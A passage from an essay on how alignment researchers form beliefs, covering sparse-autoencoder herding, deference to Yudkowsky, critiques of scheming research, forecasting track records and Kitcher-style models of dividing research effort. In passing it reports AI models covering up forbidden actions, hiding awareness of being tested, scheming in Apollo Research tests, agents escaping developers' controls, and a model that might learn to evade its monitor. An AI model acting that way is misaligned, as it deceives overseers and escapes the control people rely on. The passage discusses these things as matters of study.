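Lindsey gives reasons that barely existed in 2025, which suggests that the second team did not simply copy the first. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can learn less from their written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Meanwhile, Lindsey's team had found a method it considers more tractable, translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

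That method builds partly on the older one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. This is still an autoencoder, but it uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of latents. When they used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

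### Was it herding?

The early investment in sparse autoencoders looks like a reasonable bet. The problem was real, the first results were striking, and success would have helped almost all other interpretability work. Critics spoke openly, and about 18 months after the boom began, a team that had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders published evidence against them. The paper on random networks was the kind of small shock that Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend watching for. It barely changed insiders' views, and DeepMind's team changed course only after several negative results, so their confidence evidently did not rest only on one another's choices.

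The later crowding is harder to defend. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute, so someone could have run much the same comparison in 2024. Instead, many researchers worked on making autoencoders copy a model's activity more accurately with fewer latents. Smith and colleagues advised the field to do much less of this. A bet that makes sense for the first ten teams may not for the fiftieth. Some of the latecomers probably chose autoencoders because the tools were free and the best-known laboratories used them, but nobody seems to have surveyed them, so how many did is unknown.

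### Did the field inherit its strategy from one man?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen alleges a much larger case of herding in *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025). In 2016, he told people who asked that he worked on decision theory because it might show which kinds of agents are possible, and so how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that the subject seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The explanation he gave was also true, but it wasn't what had motivated him.

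Benson-Tilsen believes that many people also deferred to Yudkowsky, whose influence came early, on the field's overall strategy. As a result, he thinks, they put too much effort into technical research and too little into what Benson-Tilsen calls "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because people gave reasons of their own, a critic seemed to face a whole community that had thought the matter through, when she might only have needed to answer Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the widespread belief in AGI within a decade is also less of a consensus than it looks. He wants people to say when they are deferring, though he doesn't ask them to stop.

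Benson-Tilsen also called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, found this strange. In Dai's view Yudkowsky made several strategic mistakes:

- He aimed for a technological solution without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AGI.
- He thought a small team could win the race while also solving safety.
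- He expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even in decision theory, which Dai considers far from solved some 16 years later.
- He wrote very confidently and did not discourage people from deferring to him too much.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected others.

Dai says these mistakes seemed obvious to him at the time and that he argued against them in public, so he doubts the deference was unavoidable. Nobody can become an expert on everything, but people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have started by studying its strategy.

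Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of these questions could take up a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was young and just starting out. He also said he wasn't defending the deference, but arguing that it had gone badly even though people had chosen the best person available. He had spent years telling dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai admitted that he had partly misread the post, but maintained that someone can be excellent at explaining the background to a problem and still be poor at choosing what to do about it. He thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining the background, and that people deferred to him too much on strategy. Benson-Tilsen considers the explanations strong evidence of strategic ability. Dai also asked what had caused the deference, and wondered whether being paid by an organisation that Yudkowsky founded had played a part. Benson-Tilsen answered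 that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

Both men argue from memory, and neither can show what people would have done without Yudkowsky. Mathematicians and programmers tend to prefer technical problems, and a campaign against AGI would have struggled to find an audience before ChatGPT. The counts of papers and events do show limits to his influence. Only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers are about idealised agents, a subject his institute favoured for years, although much of the work on it appears elsewhere. When the institute turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, most technical researchers didn't follow. Any founder effect was probably strongest when the field had a few dozen people. The lost time may matter more than any remaining influence, since a public campaign takes years to build.

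### Is the field talking to itself?

Critics outside the safety community often object more to how few people judge the work than to any particular method. Researchers in AI ethics complain that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Many engineers answer that "justice" is hard to translate into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller describe both complaints and think each group gives policymakers an incomplete idea of what alignment means.

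Research on scheming by AI systems has faced a sharper version of the charge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one appealing anecdote from those attempts, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers suggested that she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

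The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that Nim could make sentences. When Terrace studied his videotapes, he found that Nim was often imitating what his teachers had just signed. Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetitive and added little meaning. Terrace published this in 1979, and much of the funding and enthusiasm for such research soon disappeared.

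Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack proper comparison conditions, describe models in words that assume human motives, and have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In some experiments the instructions push the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which may cue the behaviour much as Nim's teachers did. Summerfield and colleagues add that much of this research comes from a small, overlapping group of people who expect very powerful AI soon, which raises the risk of groupthink.

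The criticism of methods is sound, but the comparison has limits. AI models improve every few months, as apes did not, so a test that exaggerates what today's model would do may still give useful warning about next year's. A negative verdict on apes in 1979 could stand for decades. The two groups of researchers also asked different kinds of question. One well-documented case of a model deceiving its developers shows that this can happen, whereas one sentence produced by chance wouldn't show that an ape had language. Researchers have also answered some of the complaints with better experiments. In a 2024 study by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, some models occasionally schemed even when the instructions gave them a goal without pressing them to pursue it.

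Events have further weakened the charge, because the evidence now goes beyond anecdotes from a few worried researchers' laboratories. Lindsey's list of misbehaviour includes attacks on real people and systems, and *Media Monitor* describes a summer of disclosures that groups of AI agents had escaped their developers' controls and caused disruption on the internet. These incidents don't settle how to interpret the behaviour, since an agent can do serious damage by pursuing its task overeagerly, without any hidden plan. Tools that reveal what a model represents but doesn't output could help distinguish overeagerness from a hidden plan, if people who didn't build the tools can confirm the results.

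Insularity may therefore be a smaller problem for the field as a whole than for some of its most important claims. Of the 954 safety papers that the July 2026 count could check for that year, only 150 had a link to an established safety organisation or funder. But across all eight years, just 34 papers were about scheming and deception. Many more papers on these topics are preprints and company reports, written largely by the circle that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Danchev and colleagues found that agreement among drug studies was weaker evidence when the researchers shared colleagues and methods, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise in alignment research.

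## Whose judgement about AI has earned deference?

If agreement within a small circle is weak evidence, a newcomer might do better to ask who has judged AI well in the past. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers how a novice could compare two self-described experts who contradict each other. She can't test them against her own opinion of the subject, because she has none that she trusts. Goldman compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

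He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Alignment researchers argue at length on public forums, so their arguments are easy to find. A newcomer may be able to check some of the premises herself. Where she can't, Goldman suggests noticing who answers objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, though a quick and polished reply may only show practice in debating. This sign is weaker in disputes about future AI systems, because both sides can always give an answer that nobody can test.

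Goldman has doubts about counting how many experts agree, since a guru's followers may just repeat his opinion. Credentials are little help in a field as young as alignment. Conflicts of interest are easy to discover, but almost everyone who knows the subject well has one. Researchers at AI companies often own shares in their employers, and safety researchers have built careers on the premise that the danger from AI is real.

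That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. In 2022 few people could judge whether an AI would soon perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in July 2025 anyone could read that one had. Some philosophers object that even judging a track record takes expertise. The objection has some force here, because a newcomer has to decide which past successes are relevant to her question.

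### When experience improves judgement

A senior researcher may have twenty years of experience but no record of predictions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about the value of such experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting professionals' mistakes, while Klein had studied fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. But in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agree that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

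Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many such babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since share prices already reflect any public clue. Long-range political forecasters seem to fail it too. Philip Tetlock studied highly educated experts for fifteen years and found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

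Confidence doesn't distinguish these cases. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt as certain as before.

Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them and making his predictions come true. Alignment researchers could be misled in a similar way if they train a model until its monitor stops raising alarms. The model may be behaving well, or it may have learned to evade the monitor.

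Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have skill in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, someone who has trained hundreds of probes may be excellent at predicting which ones will work on a current model, because she finds out within hours. But nobody has had any practice with systems far more capable than people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback" and few good short-term indicators.

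### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They forecast events over the next few years and the risk of disaster by 2100, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

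| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters, but their advantage may not have come from insight. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than generalists did. People may expect a lot of the technology they work on, and AI happened to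 progress quickly enough in these years to make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend rule. On short-range questions like these, the newcomer would have lost little accuracy by ignoring the experts and extending the current trend.

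The long-range forecasts differed much more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both groups' forecasts roughly unchanged.

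The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whom to believe about 2100, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. Part of the reason is that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about the near future, so outcomes such as benchmark scores couldn't show which side was right about extinction. Some questions due in 2030 may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

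The long-range numbers have other weaknesses. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many may have joined because they were already worried. The wording of the questions can also affect the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction as "1 in how many?", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Forecasters who are used to probabilities are probably less suggestible, but if a newcomer adopts someone's estimate of 6%, that number may still partly reflect how the question was worded.

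### Were company leaders right or lucky?

Forecasts made later were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

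The forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person three hours with an 80% success rate. It did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

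Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Company leaders have an interest in predicting rapid progress, since such predictions attract investors and staff. This makes their predictions less informative, even if they are sincere. Suppose a chief executive who privately expects rapid progress would publicly predict it 95% of the time, and one who doesn't would still predict it 80% of the time. A listener who initially thinks the two equally likely should, after hearing the prediction, be only 54% confident that the executive believes it.

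The leaders may have been accurate because they see models that nobody outside the company has seen, and because they decide how much computing power to buy, so they can partly make their forecasts come true. Both are good reasons to listen to them about the next year or two. But luck is harder to rule out than the number of correct predictions suggests, because a dozen related successes are closer to one success than to twelve. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so a person who always predicts rapid progress will be right or wrong about all of them together, depending on the period.

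Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, however, because some people with no AI to sell made similar forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, described progress that many readers considered absurdly fast. Todd cites an estimate that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. It even underestimated the leading company's revenue in September 2026, at $38 billion a year compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic.

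None of this gives company leaders a record on safety. A correct forecast of how capable a model will be doesn't show that its maker can control it. Company leaders also profit if customers and governments believe that their methods for controlling AI are good enough.

### What AI experts know about the danger

People who build AI disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, though they might seem the natural ones to ask. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. One group regards AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group expects advanced systems to act as agents and to develop drives towards self-preservation and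 control.

Many of the experts surveyed hardly knew the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers, however, knew rather less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning concepts.

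People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so experts' unfamiliarity with the danger may not be why they dismiss it, and knowing an argument well doesn't make it a sound one, as Lewis's example of theist philosophers of religion shows. The sample is also weak. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

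Even a count of opinions is hard to interpret. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The newcomer would learn more by asking a sceptical expert which step of the argument fails. An expert who can name the step has at least examined the argument. The newcomer can then take the answer to someone who disagrees.

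### Yudkowsky's record

Few people have attracted as much deference on AI risk as Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. His main evidence was a series of earlier predictions:

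- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and soon transform the world, without much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and AI has since needed vast amounts of computing power and data.

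Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had large gaps. He described his own examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. After a long discussion in the comments, he conceded that he hadn't properly weighed these failures against the reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky, such as how early he had recognised the problem. Garfinkel still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

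The examples show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong about technology more than once, but not that he is less reliable than other people in the field, because Garfinkel didn't search anyone else's early writings in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks that events have fit his views better than Hanson's. His wrong predictions haven't all been too dramatic, since he also lost a bet by expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

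One researcher replied in the comments that anyone who says important things in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people without obvious failures have mostly made no bold claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought this mattered little, since deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He also wanted people to defer to a coherent worldview as a whole. For example, someone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger but ignores his view that most alignment funding achieves very little may end up with a plan that makes no sense under anyone's worldview.

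A small calculation supports him. Suppose a ten-year research programme helps only if its method works and there are ten years left. One adviser thinks the method has a 90% chance of working and that there is a 10% chance of having enough time. Another puts these chances at 10% and 90%. If the two conditions are independent, each adviser's estimates give the programme a 9% chance of helping. But if the newcomer averages their answers to each question separately, she gets 50% for both, and so a 25% chance of success, nearly three times as high as either adviser's estimate.

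His point about bold ideas also holds up. Suppose someone makes 20 claims that most experts consider only 2% likely, says he is 90% sure of each, and is right about nine. He is badly overconfident, but a researcher looking for neglected ideas would benefit greatly from reading him. This doesn't undermine most of Garfinkel's case, because he was objecting to people who adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities, and he too recommended reading the arguments.

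Sometimes the right decision depends on the probability. A second commenter pointed out that someone who is 99.99% sure AI will kill everyone must think that preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, while someone who puts the risk at 50% thinks it matters in half of them. A funder whose estimate rises from 50% to 99.99% should therefore value pandemic prevention 1/5,000 as much.

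The defender of worldviews answered that a funder should give each credible worldview a share of the money and spend that share according to the worldview, rather than put Yudkowsky's number into a calculation at all. This prevents one extreme estimate from determining the whole budget, but the funder still has to choose the shares, and cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money. The two commenters agreed that shares should ideally depend on how well each person's past advice would have worked, though one thought this would be extremely hard to find out.

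Deferring to whole worldviews has a drawback that neither of them stressed. If expertise is as patchy as Kahneman and Klein believe, a worldview will usually mix things its holder has had a chance to learn with things nobody could have learned. Yudkowsky saw early that advanced AI might be dangerous, but in the same years he badly underestimated how much computing power it would need. The newcomer can work out what plan an adviser's beliefs imply when taken together, and still replace any belief that someone has since tested.

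### Forecasting progress and choosing an approach

The records described so far mostly concern how fast AI will improve. These predictions come with dates and test scores, so people get feedback on them within a year or two. Good forecasts of this kind are also becoming easy to obtain. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He lists conditional questions, about what will happen if something else does, among the remaining challenges.

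A newcomer choosing an alignment approach wants to know how much safer advanced AI would be if more people worked on interpretability. But she will see only what happens with the number who actually do, while other researchers try other methods on the same systems. If nothing goes wrong, it may be unclear which method prevented harm, or whether the systems were dangerous in the first place.

Smaller questions about alignment methods do get answered. Smith and colleagues, for example, expected sparse autoencoders to beat linear probes and published the result that proved them wrong. If researchers regularly recorded such expectations before running their experiments, a newcomer could learn within a few years who has good judgement about methods on current models. She would still need to be careful about trusting the same people on far more capable systems, because in the 2022 tournament forecasters'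 accuracy about the next few years did not predict their views about the rest of the century.

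## How should a small field divide its people among approaches?

Nobody has a proven record of choosing alignment methods for far more capable systems, so even a newcomer who defers as wisely as possible may end up on the wrong approach. Unlike one person, a field can protect itself against this by putting people on several approaches at once.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces the problem with a fable about chemists in the 1780s choosing between phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49% until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession works on phlogiston that morning and switches to the new chemistry as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist is being reasonable, but a ruler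 in charge of their research would never assign them all to a theory with a 51% chance of being right.

### How many people should work on each approach?

In Kitcher's model, an approach's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. In one version, the first few people make the most difference:

$$p(n) = p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here *n* is the number of people, *p* is the chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly extra effort raises the chance of success. The goal is to maximise the chance that at least one approach succeeds.

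Suppose 100 alignment researchers have two approaches to choose from. With *n* people, the first succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−n/20)) and the second with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)). If all 100 work on the first, it has a 49.7% chance of success. Moving 30 of them to the second lowers that chance only to 48.5%, because the last 30 were adding very little, and gives the second a 15.5% chance.

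How much the field gains depends on whether the approaches tend to fail together. If their failures are independent, the second approach succeeds in 15.5% of the cases where the first fails, and the total chance of success is 0.485 + 0.515 × 0.155, or about 56%. If the second can succeed only when the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same assumption about how models store information, assigning the 30 people to it lowers the total to 48.5%. Kitcher assumes instead that the two can't both succeed, which simplifies the algebra, and says the general conclusions hold without this assumption.

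| People on first / second approach | The two can't both succeed | Failures are independent | Second succeeds only if first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 / 10 | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| 70 / 30 | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| 50 / 50 | 64% | 56% | 46% |

At the best split, one more person would add equally to the total on either approach. On Kitcher's assumption, this gives

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

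where *N* is the size of the field and *n* is the number who should work on the first approach, here 59. With independent failures the best number is 64, but the field doesn't need to be precise, since any split from 50/50 to 80/20 gives about 56%.

Spreading people across approaches also protects a field that has misjudged them. Suppose everyone has the two approaches' potentials reversed, so that the first is really 0.2 and the second 0.5. A field that put all 100 people on the first approach would have a 20% chance of success, while one that split them 64/36 would have a 53% chance.

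The newcomer can use the same reasoning. If 100 people already work on the first approach and nobody works on the second, joining the first would add about 0.02 percentage points to the field's chances, and starting on the second would add about 0.5. She would therefore contribute far more by starting on the second, even though she thinks it is much less promising. This comparison assumes that failures are independent and that one person can make a useful start alone.

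Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once someone has it, and this assumption matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose a field tries five approaches, none of which works, and each independently has a 10% chance of passing the available tests anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 41%, compared with 10% if the field had tried only one. If developers trust whichever method passes, the wider search makes a false sense of safety more likely. A field that spreads its people over more approaches therefore needs better tests, and some of its people will have to build them.

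### What would make researchers spread out?

Researchers mostly choose their own approaches. If each picks the one with the better prospects, all 100 will pick the first. Kitcher suggests that selfish motives might divide them better. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize, and that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the prize. With all 100 on the first approach, each has about a 0.5% chance of winning. Someone who left to work alone on the second would have nearly a 1% chance, so people start to leave. With the figures above, they stop at a split of 79 to 21, when nobody can gain by moving. The field's chance of success is then about 56%, almost the highest possible.

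In a 2003 paper, Michael Strevens examined how scientists award credit, which mostly goes to whoever makes a discovery first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, though the rule can look unfair to someone who finishes a week later. The rule makes a less promising approach less attractive, because researchers who take it may succeed and still not finish first. In the example, if two successful teams are equally likely to finish first, the split moves to about 86/14 and the field's chance of success falls to 54%. That split is still better than the one pure truth-seeking would produce, but it leaves too few people on the less promising approach.

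Prizes work only if people can tell who has won, and no one can yet tell which alignment method will control a superhuman system. Researchers instead get citations, grants and job offers for work that their colleagues admire now, and those rewards may attract people to an already crowded approach.

In a 1977 essay, Thomas Kuhn gave a different explanation of why scientists spread out. He argued that they share values, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but weigh them differently, so reasonable people can choose different theories given the same evidence. He saw this as a way for the group to spread its risk. If all scientists followed one exact rule, they would all switch theories at once, like the chemists in Kitcher's fable.

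Kitcher goes further and values a stubborn minority even when everyone ought to agree that its theory is worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with a few people like du Toit, whether or not they were reasonable.

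### Can researchers share too much?

In an information cascade, people go wrong because they see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which researchers share all their results but can still settle on the wrong answer, because they get evidence only about approaches that someone is trying.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe a simple version with doctors:

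1. An old drug is known to work half the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, updates her confidence by Bayes' theorem, and chooses again.
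4. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one any more, and the mistake is permanent.

The new drug is better, but it will still cure fewer than half the patients in about 46% of these trials. If all the doctors see all the results, a run of unlucky trials can turn everyone against the drug at once. If they are arranged in a ring, so that each sees only two neighbours' results, those trials influence fewer doctors. Some keep using the drug, and their later results can persuade the others to try it again. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better option.

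Stubbornness has a similar effect. Doctors who start with very firm opinions keep testing the new drug through a bad run. Because they need a lot of evidence to change their minds, it helps if they see everyone's results. But if doctors are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds. The aim is "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for each option to get a fair test and then ends.

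#### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting the species that causes most ulcers. Researchers concentrated on stomach acid for the next three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that species. Zollman concluded that Palmer's study had been too influential, and that the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had read or believed it.

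Researchers had largely given up on bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers before Palmer published. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. The word "acid" or a variant of it appeared in 145, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail.

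Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work, and many doctors had come to blame stress, especially during the Second World War. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that wide readership is as harmful as the model implies, since more readers might notice a study's flaws. Two researchers had warned about the stain used in Palmer's 1954 study before it was published, and Palmer cited them.

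Radomski and colleagues searched one database in one language, so they may have missed people who were still working on bacteria elsewhere. Even so, their search removes the best-known example of a field that went wrong by communicating too well, and they think another will be hard to find. The ulcer story still shows what can happen when nobody is left working on an unpopular idea.

#### How often does the effect occur?

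Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with a wider range of numbers. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 patients gives the wrong answer only about 5% of the time, so everyone soon learns which drug is better. The advantage also shrank when each doctor treated more patients or the group was larger. When the new drug worked 50.1% of the time, a hundred fully connected doctors found it in 99.1% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. A hundred doctors in a ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

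Less communication therefore helps only when the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and the data are scarce. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, cite one in which teams of six people developed technologies in stages. Teams whose members all saw one another's innovations failed to find the best technology, while less connected teams were much more likely to find it. But Wu and O'Connor also cite an experiment in which poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

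#### Is alignment hard enough?

Alignment seems to fit the description on some questions. A dozen people may be working on a particular method, and a year of experiments on today's models may provide little evidence about whether it will control a much more capable system. Other questions are easier. When Google DeepMind's researchers compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, the result was clear enough that hiding it from other researchers would only have wasted their time.

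Even on the hard questions, the model may overstate the benefit of patience. Each trial in the model is noisy but unbiased, so people find the truth if they keep testing. But experiments on current AI systems could all be wrong about future systems in the same direction, and more testing on current systems would not correct the mistake. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real communities these simple models describe.

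A field has better remedies than withholding data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers can see all the data and still keep testing an approach that looks worse, or can demand more evidence before they abandon it. But each researcher would rather leave this work to others, since she learns as much from their failed experiments as from her own.

Wu and O'Connor compare the many ways disagreement persists in models. Mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between groups both help. In another model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised one, and the marginalised group becomes more accurate because it learns from both groups. Nobody should recommend most of these as policy. Wu and O'Connor would rather have funders coordinate who works on what, promote the work of marginalised scholars, and require companies to share their research.

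The last proposal concerns AI companies directly. In one of Wu's models, a small group reads everyone's results but hides its own. Its members become more accurate because the others, who have less evidence, spend longer testing options, and the group learns from those tests without running them. Secrecy keeps more approaches in use in this model, but only the group that hides its results benefits.

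### Can good researchers form a bad group?

Stubbornness that looks unreasonable in an individual doctor can make a group of doctors more reliable. More generally, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue in *The Independence Thesis* that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. They call a method of choosing good if the chance that its user picks the best option approaches certainty in the long run. They prove that a method can be good for one person alone but bad for a group, and the reverse.

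A researcher who at step *n* tries a random approach with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise uses whichever has done best so far, will eventually find the best approach if she works alone. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so she never stops trying other approaches. Now suppose she explores less when she can see other people's results, which seems sensible, and that with one colleague her probability falls to 1/*n*². Those terms add up to only about 1.6, so she can expect to make one or two random tries in her whole life. Her colleague does the same, so they may both settle on a poor approach for good.

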